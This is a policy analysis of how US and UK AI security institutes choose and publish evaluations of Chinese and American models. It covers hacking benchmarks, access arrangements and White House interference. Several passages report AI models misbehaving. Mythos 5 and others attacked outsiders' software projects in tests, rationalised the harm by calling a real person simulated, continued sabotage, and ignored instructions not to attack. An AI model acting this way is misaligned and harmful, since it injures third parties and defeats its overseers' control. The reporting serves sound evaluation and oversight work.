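Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 flaws in Chrome. A model earns credit for each stage of an attack, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code on the target, which counts as a full exploit. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack on it. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven of ten.

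The simulated network has no active defenders, and the model starts with access to it. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended business systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it access.

The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the most that the models could do. This is a fair comparison of ability, but the American scores describe versions that ordinary customers cannot use. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that such hacking skills are almost impossible to reach through public services. A criminal choosing between the public versions might get more help from Kimi K3.

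The testers reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks, but they published no matching test of the American models with their filters on. CAISI had included such a test in its GLM-5.2 report the week before.

Shen (2026) notes in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the testers named Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 but not the leading American models. They gave only averages for the American models, so readers cannot tell how any one of them did. Researchers who wrote about "DBMS-X" made a similar compromise with database companies.

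In CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, even Mythos Preview scored only 57% on ExploitBench. The unnamed models averaged 76.2%, so they were probably newer. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are obvious candidates, because UK AISI began running them on hacking tasks with their filters off two days after publication. GLM-5.2's own score rose from 21% to 24.4% between the two documents, perhaps because the testers had changed something in the set-up, so this inference is rough.

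It is unclear why the names are missing. The testers needed the developers' cooperation to test the models with safeguards off, and the developers may have required anonymity. But CAISI had named Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the GLM-5.2 report after testing them with safeguards off, so developers do not always require it. The developers of the newest models may have insisted on stricter terms. Fear of embarrassing them seems an unlikely reason, since their models won every comparison, but a company might not want its model known as the best at breaking into computers, and officials might not want that known either. Or the testers may have thought that a report about Kimi K3 needed only an American average.

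### How the testers reached Kimi K3

Moonshot had promised to release Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, four days after the assessment came out. CAISI therefore could not have downloaded them from a public website, which is how it got the weights for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Neither institute has explained publicly how it got access, but there are some clues.

UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their hacking tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which suggests that the model was running on someone else's machines. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published the same month, says that the institute planned to repeat its usual tests on Kimi K3 once the weights were public. It would have had little reason to wait if Moonshot had privately given it a copy. The most likely means of access was Moonshot's own online service, which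 had offered the model since 16 July. There is no sign of an access agreement with Moonshot.

Using that service would also explain why the testers ran so few tests. A developer that runs the model can see every question, which would spoil a private benchmark for future use. ExploitBench is already public, so using it didn't carry that risk. As a result, Kimi K3's overall hacking score was based on that one benchmark and had a wider margin of error than the other models' scores.

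If this account is right, Kimi K3 was effectively a closed model when the institutes tested it, since Moonshot could have monitored their traffic and shut their account. The testers still published its name, its scores and the failure of its safeguards within a week, so having the weights cannot explain their frankness. They had probably not promised Moonshot secrecy, and they had little future access to lose, because anyone would be able to download the model a few days later.

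### Whether the imbalance runs the other way

The Just Security essay argues that the public knows too little about Chinese models, not about American ones. According to the essay, American developers test their models rigorously and publish long accounts of the results, while Chinese developers do neither. It also argues that outside experts have made this worse by studying American models closely and giving China "a free pass". On this view, CAISI's reports on Chinese models correct an imbalance, and CAISI should publish more of them, faster.

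A count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, summarised in China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), supports the point about developers. It covered 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31 of them (3.6%) had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the model, and only nine of those results were available by launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models, though the companies may have run tests privately. The count treats a minor variant the same as a flagship, and without an equivalent figure for American companies it can't measure the gap between the two countries.

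The British record also supports the essay. According to Just Security, Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to get its own assessment from the UK AI Security Institute, whose publications before 2026 had covered only American systems. The institute's list of publications includes evaluations of the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In November 2025 it also published tests of whether Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 behaved as intended.

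UK AISI has also published harsh findings. On 28 September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The White House's request to withhold new models from the institute had become public four days earlier, so UK AISI's access to the next OpenAI model was in doubt when it published the finding.

UK AISI, however, was testing open-weight models without publishing the results, so "a free pass" is too strong. In 2025 it found that open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best closed ones at hacking, but it did not publish this until July 2026, in its study of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Developers' confidentiality terms can't explain the wait, because the models were free to download. Like the delay over R1, this shows that testers sometimes withhold results on open-weight models for their own reasons.

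The July study was fair to the Chinese models. Across 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months before it. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On tasks that both models solved every time, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. UK AISI said it had probably underestimated the open models slightly because it had not tried to tune them for the tests. It named the American models in this study, all of which were at least several months old.

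Much of the disagreement arises because people are counting different things. The Just Security essay covers everything the public can learn about a model, including what its developer publishes. By that measure, the public probably can learn more about American models. But a long report from OpenAI doesn't show how open CAISI is.

CAISI has a small budget, and the essay suggests that this could explain the lopsided record without fear of developers or favouritism. A report on a Chinese model whose developer has published no safety results adds more to public knowledge than another report on an American model that comes with a long system card. A tester trying to be as useful as possible might therefore put most of its effort into Chinese models.

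That would explain which models CAISI chose to test, but not why it didn't publish its results for American models once the testing was done. Confirming in a single sentence that the attack on ChatGPT Agent worked about half the time would have taken almost no extra effort, and readers would not have had to rely on OpenAI's account.

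## Cases where nationality and access do not coincide

The leading Chinese models are mostly open-weight and the leading American ones are mostly closed. Comparing CAISI's reports on the two groups therefore can't show whether it treats models differently because of the developer's nationality or because of how its staff got access to them. The models that separate these two factors are American and European open-weight models, American closed models already on sale, and Chinese closed models.

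### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the predictions for CAISI. "Frank" means that CAISI publishes a report devoted to the model, naming it and including any unfavourable figures, and "quiet" means that it publishes little or nothing.

| Kind of model | Example | Unequal access | Favouritism towards American firms | Mandate to assess adversaries | Fear of helping attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
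| Chinese, open-weight | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Frank | Frank | Frank | Frank |
| Chinese, closed | Qwen4-Max | Frank, with gaps | Frank | Frank | Frank |
| American, open-weight | gpt-oss | Frank | Quiet | Quiet | Frank |
| American, closed, on sale | GPT-5 | Fairly frank | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet about the strongest |
| American, closed, before release | GPT-6 Astra | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet about the strongest |
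| Allied, open-weight | Mistral Large 4 | Frank | Frank | Quiet | Frank |

Most of CAISI's work falls in the first and fifth rows, where the explanations make almost the same predictions. American open-weight models are a better test, because unequal access predicts a frank report on them, while favouritism and a mandate both predict no report.

Models from allied countries help to distinguish favouritism towards American firms from a mandate to assess adversaries. Favouritism gives CAISI no reason to spare the French company Mistral, which competes with American developers, whereas a mandate to assess adversaries gives it no reason to test Mistral.

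The last column depends on how dangerous a model is, regardless of who made it. It appears to depend on nationality only because the strongest hacking models so far have been American and closed.

### American and allied open-weight models

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, in two sizes, on 5 August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the models come with the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and a usage policy, and they show their full chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. Testers can download them as freely as DeepSeek's models.

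CAISI does not appear to have published an evaluation devoted to gpt-oss or any other American open-weight model. Eight weeks after gpt-oss was released, CAISI used it as one of four American comparison models in its evaluation of DeepSeek. It later published individual scores in which gpt-oss ranked below DeepSeek at fixing software bugs. CAISI has therefore published unfavourable scores for a named American open-weight model, but only in reports about Chinese models.

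A lack of users can't explain why gpt-oss didn't get its own CAISI report. In its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI found that a month after release, Kimi had 10% as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss, so gpt-oss had about twice R1's downloads or more. CAISI cited the rapid spread of DeepSeek's models as a reason to worry about their flaws, and by that measure gpt-oss deserved a report too.

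OpenAI's gpt-oss is a flawed test of the structural explanation, because OpenAI also makes closed models that CAISI wants to see early. It could respond to a harsh report on gpt-oss by delaying CAISI's access to the next GPT. A better test would be an open-weight model from an American company that has no access agreement with CAISI.

Amazon, an American company, released the weights of a model called Ergo on 1 December 2026 and presented it as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). CAISI's fastest report on a Chinese model took a week and most took about a month, so the lack of a report in Ergo's first days is not significant. Even a longer delay would be hard to interpret, because CAISI had stopped publishing its research by early November. Earlier candidates for a CAISI report included Meta's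 Llama and Nvidia's Nemotron models, which are American and open-weight and come from companies that are not among the five with agreements.

How much should the missing reports count? Suppose, with invented numbers, that unequal access is the whole explanation. A small tester might still have a 60% chance of never getting round to a report on an American open-weight model. If a mandate or favouritism is the explanation instead, the chance of silence might be 95%. Someone who started at 50% for unequal access should then move to

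0.6 / (0.6 + 0.95) ≈ 39%

The absence of a critical report on an American open-weight model counts slightly against the structural explanation. A single such report would have had a much larger effect, raising the probability of that explanation to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.05), or about 89%.

CAISI may also choose Chinese models because they have been the strongest open-weight models. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China concluded that the United States had no open-weight model that could compete with the Chinese ones on price and performance. UK AISI's July 2026 study of how far the leading open-weight models trail in hacking also covered two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. UK AISI has no American mandate to assess adversaries, so its inclusion of these models makes CAISI's choice look less political.

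Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October 2026, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). CAISI does not appear to have published a report on it or on any earlier Mistral model. If CAISI were mainly trying to help American firms sell their products, a critical report on a European competitor would have been useful, so the lack of one is slight evidence against favouritism. A mandate limited to adversaries would also easily explain the lack of a report, as would a small budget spent on the strongest models.

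### Testing a closed model as a customer

A tester that examines a closed model through a customer account needs no access agreement, but it has to accept the developer's terms of use. These terms are most restrictive for the tests most likely to embarrass the developer. In 2025, OpenAI's terms of use prohibited customers from bypassing its protective measures, and Anthropic's usage policy prohibited jailbreaking without the company's authorisation. A tester could run a mathematics benchmark without breaking either rule, but it would still need the developer's permission to measure how often a jailbreak works.

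A developer can enforce its terms by closing a tester's account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that some researchers feared suspension or legal action for testing models' safety or publishing their findings. A company would probably hesitate to ban a government body, but its automated misuse detection might suspend the account anyway, because testing a model's hacking ability looks much like using the model to hack.

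The developer's filters also distort the scores. If a model could solve a share *s* of a set of tasks, and filters block a share *f* of them regardless of difficulty, the tester will measure

*s*(1 − *f*)

A model that can solve 70% of the tasks would score only 42% if filters blocked 40% of them. That score is a fair estimate of what an ordinary customer gets, but a poor estimate of what someone who stole the weights, or a customer with a good jailbreak, could do. UK AISI can switch the filters off because developers treat it as a "trusted testing partner", in the words of AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

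Customers may not see a model's full reasoning either. In their October 2026 study of Mythos 5, Järviniemi and colleagues ran most of their tests of the model with summarised reasoning, which was enough to count its actions. To study why it acted, they ran more tests with the full reasoning text, and they called this analysis crucial to understanding the incident. Anyone who runs gpt-oss or DeepSeek on their own machines gets the full text automatically.

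The most capable models may not be available through an ordinary account. Business Matters reported that Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only through two vetted programmes, one for defensive security professionals and one for life scientists. A tester would have to apply to the developer for a place, much as it would for pre-release access.

The government buys a great deal, and a buyer can make testing a condition of the sale. According to NIST, CAISI has a memorandum with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, to support evaluation when the government procures models for USAi, its shared AI service. But this testing is meant to inform the purchase, and agencies often don't publish such assessments.

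CAISI's studies of agent hijacking and of cheating in tests include some unflattering results about commercially available American models. If either favouritism or a mandate explained what CAISI publishes, we would expect fewer such results. But the hijacking study came out before CAISI received its new duties, and both studies used the models only to illustrate a testing method.

### Chinese closed models and apps

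Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November 2026 without releasing its weights and claimed that it rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). No government evaluation of it seems to have appeared by early December, but the model was only weeks old and CAISI had already stopped publishing, so the lack of an evaluation is very weak evidence of anything.

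The American and British testers published a frank assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, while Moonshot still held the weights, and they probably reached the model as customers. A second example comes from Taiwan, where the National Security Bureau, an intelligence agency, published an inspection of five Chinese AI apps in November 2025: DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Baidu's Yiyan, Alibaba's Tongyi and Tencent's Yuanbao.

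The inspectors checked each app against 15 indicators of how it handles a phone's data and permissions. Tongyi failed 11 of them, Doubao and Yuanbao 10 each, Yiyan 9 and DeepSeek 8. The inspectors also questioned the apps and reported answers supporting Beijing's position on Taiwan's status. The bureau needed only the apps themselves to run these tests, and it named every product and published the unfavourable results.

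An app inspection is narrower than a model evaluation. It can show that an app asks for a user's location, but not how well the model behind it could write an exploit. Taiwan's bureau also had an obvious reason to publish, since it regards China as a threat. All five apps were Chinese, so the inspection doesn't show how the bureau would treat an American one.

South Korea's privacy regulator has legal powers over companies that serve Korean users, so it could question DeepSeek and publish its conclusions without first promising secrecy in exchange for access. In 2025 it announced that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a company affiliated with ByteDance without the users' consent.

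All these bodies were open about closed Chinese services. This fits the structural explanation, because none of them appears to have promised the developer confidentiality, but it fits favouritism and mandates equally well. To tell these explanations apart, a tester would have to examine a closed Chinese model under a confidentiality agreement, but there is no public example of that.

### UK AISI's results on Anthropic's models

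Comparing different testers is more informative than comparing different models. UK AISI also depends on voluntary access to American closed models, but it has often published its findings and named the models.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model could complete these expert-level challenges before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

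Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the result is little evidence of whether it could attack the equipment itself. UK AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended businesses once it had access to their networks, and later reached much the same conclusion about Kimi K3. Because the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended business.

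The evaluation does not mention any review by Anthropic, which is weak evidence that none took place. Anthropic would also have had little reason to object, since it had declined to release the model publicly because of its hacking ability, and UK AISI's results supported that decision. A later version of Mythos completed all of the institute's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

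The UK AI Security Institute's candour is easier to judge from its tests of whether models behave as intended, because a bad result is clearly bad for the developer. One test checked whether models would continue an act of sabotage. Mythos Preview actively continued 7% of the time, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6, 4% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7.

The October 2026 investigation of Mythos 5 is even more critical. It followed the July incident, in which the model tried to slip malicious code into a stranger's software project. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35.

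Järviniemi and colleagues first went back to the moment when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. During long tasks, a model periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary and continues from it. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test, then let the model continue in a simulation. They tested nine levels of evidence, from zero to 16 added statements, with 25 runs at each level.

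With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

The model often justified its actions by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. When asked directly, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project in 90% of its answers, though many human programmers keep such a file. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its environment was artificial. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" because every faulty argument they recorded favoured continuing the task.

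They then built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether other models would attack outsiders too. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
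| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

Some of these rates are hard to interpret. Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet. Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs and might have attacked more often with more memory. Suspicion of a test is less likely to explain Mythos 5's behavior, since it mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of the runs that the researchers checked for this.

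UK AISI could hardly have hidden the July incident, but it had already published an account of it in August. It did not have to build 100 more scenarios or publish attack rates for six models that had no known part in the incident.

### Signs of developer review

Anthropic was closely involved in the October work, and it and UK AISI published their reports on the same day. UK AISI ran the simulations with its own version of Petri, a testing tool released by Anthropic, and used Anthropic's Opus 5 both to play the simulated world and to classify the results. Opus 5 therefore classified its own results as well as those of other models, although the model with the worst results was also Anthropic's.

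There is no sign that Anthropic controlled the conclusions. AISI (2026) described the company's analysis as independent, and Anthropic used the same word for UK AISI's report. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two disagreed publicly over whether the newer models behaved well because of better training or because they were more aware of being tested. A company with the final say over the text would probably have removed the less flattering explanation. UK AISI also arranged to give the transcripts to METR, the non-profit evaluator, for a separate review.

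Anthropic may still have had a right to see the report in advance and remove confidential details, as its usual terms for outside evaluators allow. If so, that kind of review does not rule out a severe report.

### Consent, distance or habit

Developers' consent could explain why UK AISI publishes more than CAISI only if CAISI's renegotiated agreements are much stricter than UK AISI's, or if CAISI doesn't ask for permission to publish. Anthropic shared its models and transcripts with UK AISI knowing that a report would follow, and it gains some credibility by accepting public criticism. CAISI deals with the same companies, and a developer that let UK AISI report that its model had attacked a stranger would have little reason to stop CAISI from publishing the success rate of an already fixed jailbreak.

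Being foreign might also help UK AISI publish about American models. It has no duty to act as American industry's point of contact, and its ministers gain nothing by announcing that American AI dominates. But it is at greater risk than CAISI of losing access, as became clear in September when the White House asked developers to hold back new models. A foreign tester may also favour companies based in its own country. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and none of the eight models in the October investigation was Google's. That is weak evidence of favouritism, since the incident involved only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

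Habit also matters, because staff who are used to publishing their test results will expect to publish the next ones. UK AISI employs researchers who write papers under their own names, and it has kept the same people on this work. Souly, Kirk, D'Cruz and Davies, who wrote the Mythos 5 investigation with two others, had earlier tested whether models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants. The resulting paper, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found no confirmed sabotage by any of four models, but reported that Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research.

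The joint reports of 2024 help decide between these explanations. That year the two institutes tested the same unreleased models from the same developers and jointly published frank findings. UK AISI was as foreign then as it is now, and both institutes depended on voluntary access. Both routinely published their findings at the time, but only the British institute still does, so the cause is probably something that changed only on the American side.

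CAISI's agreements with developers and its instructions from the government both changed. If the agreements became stricter, access could still explain why CAISI publishes less about American closed models, but outsiders can't check this because they haven't seen the terms. The general difficulty of getting access to closed models can't be the explanation, because UK AISI faces it too.

### If Chinese developers close their models

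Governments can test Chinese companies' best models without consent only as long as the companies keep giving them away. In April 2026, the House committees began examining American firms' use of these models. Their main examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool. The inquiry covered where the models came from, how they were trained and how companies acquire them, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), a press release of 20 November.

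In its report on the inquiry, the House Homeland Security Committee describes open weights as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and argues that the strategy has now moved on to charging for them. Under some new licences, a big company that wants to use a model commercially has to strike its own deal with the developer. The committee adds that Beijing has reportedly weighed limits on foreigners' use of China's strongest models. The report is a political document written to make a strong case against Chinese technology, but Alibaba's decision to withhold Qwen4-Max's weights is consistent with the committee's argument.

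The new licences would make little difference to a tester, but closing the weights would matter a great deal. CAISI would have to test through an account, with Chinese filters in place. The developer could read its questions, so CAISI would probably stop using its private benchmarks. The developer could also change the model after the report came out, and nobody could then repeat the tests.

If Chinese models were closed, they might appear less dangerous than they are. According to the House report, it costs a few thousand dollars to strip the safeguards from an open-weight model made by Z.ai, which the report calls by its former name, Zhipu. Testers can also strip them to measure what the model can do. With a closed model, blocked requests would lower the measured score, so CAISI's estimates of how many months China trails would grow for reasons unrelated to ability.

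Private testers would lose access too. According to the report, an American developer found in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits at about the level of Mythos Preview. A competitor could check this for itself because the weights were public.

If Beijing barred foreigners from the best Chinese models altogether, testers would have only the older weights they had already downloaded. Those would still matter, since businesses and criminals would go on using them, but testing them would reveal less and less about the Chinese frontier.

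Congress may ask for more reports on Chinese models just as those reports become harder to write. The House report's 12 recommendations include systematic evaluation of Chinese models and an American open-weight initiative (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). If that initiative produces models as strong as the Chinese ones, CAISI will no longer be able to say that the best open-weight models are all foreign, and it will be harder to justify not publishing reports on American ones.

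A Chinese company that closed its models might give testers access, as American companies do. Z.ai already offers outside evaluators a version of its model without filters or refusal training. Under the structural explanation, if CAISI accepted early access to a closed Chinese model in return for confidentiality, it would disclose as little about that model as it does about OpenAI's.

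## Mandates and White House orders as other explanations

CAISI's publication record could be much the same even if no developer could withhold a model. Its official instructions may explain the reports on Chinese models. The White House may be deciding what CAISI publishes, or officials may be holding back results that could help an attacker.

### What the AI Action Plan asked for

The Trump administration released America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. In the copy archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), three instructions bear most directly on which models CAISI tests:

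| What CAISI is to test for | Whose models | Told to publish? |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship and agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points | Chinese developers' | Yes, "as appropriate" |
| Security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence, along with capabilities and adoption | Adversaries', with American models for comparison | No |
| National security risks, such as help with hacking or biological weapons | Frontier developers', "in partnership with" them | No |

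The instruction to publish is in the plan's section on free speech and covers only political content. CAISI could have satisfied it with a short report on how DeepSeek's models answer political questions. Its September 2025 report also covered hacking, software engineering, cost, security and downloads. Those subjects fit the plan's instruction on adversaries' systems, which doesn't mention publication.

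In its press release, NIST combined the two instructions and described the plan as directing CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. It omitted "as appropriate" and the limit to political content. The Commerce Department therefore read its mandate broadly when it wanted to publish. Officials who wanted to publish less could have relied on the omitted words.

The plan gives a different reason for testing American models. Because the United States leads in AI, the risks in its models are a preview of what adversaries will have later. Results gathered for this purpose are mainly useful to the government, and the plan neither calls for CAISI to publish them nor forbids it. Testers can publish without being required to. The 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced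 Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but the American institute still published two frank reports that year.

The plan may also help explain why CAISI has not published a report on gpt-oss or another American open-weight model. It calls for "leading open models founded on American values" and directs Commerce officials to encourage smaller businesses to adopt open models. A critical report on an American open-weight model would not break any instruction, but it would be awkward for a department that is supposed to promote such models.

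In NIST's press release on the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited the evaluation to President Trump's plan, said it showed that "American AI dominates", and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested three models from one Chinese company, so its results could not support a conclusion about foreign AI in general.

Lutnick's attitude to American developers was very different. When he renamed the institute in June 2025, he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been justified "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Neither statement is an order to suppress results about American models, but CAISI's staff could easily have concluded that their department wanted bad news about DeepSeek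 more than bad news about OpenAI.

DeepSeek-R1 is the best evidence that the mandate mattered. The Commerce Department had held back CAISI's R1 results for months, but ten weeks after the plan came out, CAISI published an evaluation that included R1. Access to R1 had not changed in the meantime. Part of the evaluation was new work on V3.1, which DeepSeek did not release until August, but the plan gave the department's leaders a reason to publish that they did not have in the spring.

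### How the White House intervened in 2026

In April 2026 the White House replaced CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had come from Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration over the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models. A Commerce Department official told The Daily Signal only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

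By 11 May the Commerce Department had removed from its website CAISI's 5 May announcement of three new testing agreements. The link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's own site, Reuters reported, and neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the removal. According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, CAISI's staff were told to take the page down but were not told why. The page contained no test results, but its removal showed that CAISI had little control over its own public statements.

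Officials were arguing at the time over who should test advanced models. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, wanted a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence, a proposal Lawfare also describes. Commerce officials replied that putting intelligence agencies in charge would discourage companies from cooperating voluntarily, and that other countries would see the testing as a weapon. Their reply supports one part of the structural explanation, because it shows that American officials worried developers might stop cooperating. But their concern was about who would run the tests, not what CAISI might publish.

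Trump was due to sign an executive order on the subject on 21 May but called it off at the last minute, saying it could "dull America's edge". Accounts of that draft conflict. According to The Next Web, it would have given CAISI a formal mandate. But BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, found that the signed order was the first version to list the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes CAISI, among the officials to be consulted. The draft had also allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners, which the signed order cut to 30.

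Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of developing a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and setting the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They must consult several officials, including the Commerce Secretary (through the director of NIST). The order does not mention CAISI.

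One passage of the order is ambiguous about who controls the results. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director. This could mean that the director decides what to share, but it more naturally means that the director decides which models count as covered, because the preceding sentence uses "determine" for the threshold. Either way, the passage concerns sharing with developers and researchers, and nothing in the order requires CAISI to stop publishing.

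On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had separately told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. CAISI was to keep testing models and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman did not address the pause and told the Journal that Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

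Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. His office had proposed the rival evaluation centre a month earlier, and some officials believed the new order gave another group work that CAISI was already doing, so rivalry between agencies is a plausible motive for the pause. A request from developers is a less plausible explanation, at least in the case of OpenAI, which had called for a stronger CAISI only the week before.

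CAISI nevertheless published its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, 38 days after the Journal's report, and its joint assessment with UK AISI of Kimi K3 on 23 July. Officials may have exempted Chinese models from the pause or approved these two reports individually, but no public document shows which. If they exempted Chinese models, the pause directly added to the imbalance, because it stopped CAISI from publishing reports on American models only.

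Fall resigned between the two publications, after three months as director. Collins (2026) reports in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* that nobody gave a reason. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting director of CAISI, which still had no permanent head in November.

By then CAISI officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press for ABC News' report of 8 November. Some critics feared the government might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement.

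### The missing censorship results

CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek in September 2025 and Kimi K2 Thinking that December both measured how far the models repeated Communist Party narratives. Neither of the two July reports includes such results. The 21-page report on GLM-5.2 covers overall capability, hacking, agent security and safeguards, and the Kimi K3 assessment covers only hacking. CAISI had thus stopped publishing results on the one subject where the Action Plan explicitly tells it to publish.

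Access can't be the reason, since CAISI had GLM-5.2's weights on its own servers. A private company, Vals AI, later carried out a similar study without government help. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions in several languages. Some tests varied the description of the user or ran the model inside an agent harness. Ozerov counted a response as leaning towards China if it agreed with official positions, portrayed the Chinese government favourably by Western liberal-democratic standards, or sided with government authority on a question of values.

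Ozerov found that some Chinese models readily criticised their government. GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes when asked whether China violates human rights, and cited documentation by the United Nations and others. A similar result for GLM-5.2 would have been less useful to officials who wanted to warn people against Chinese AI. But GLM-5.2 is a different model, and CAISI's report does not show whether its staff ran the test. They may have dropped it to save time, given their small budget.

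### What members of Congress asked

Senator Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and AI companies, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He read the executive order as leaving decisions about sharing assessments to the NSA's director. Budd also accepted part of the administration's case, citing the risk that adversaries could steal American technology or that hostile states could disrupt it with malicious prompts and poisoned data.

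Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He asked the department to justify the changes of director, the removal of the May announcement and the block on CAISI's assessment reports, and set a deadline of 1 September. He also asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship. Khanna described CAISI as refusing to publish such findings, which assumes that it had some. One of his questions cites reports that the White House ousted Fall, although he writes elsewhere that Fall resigned.

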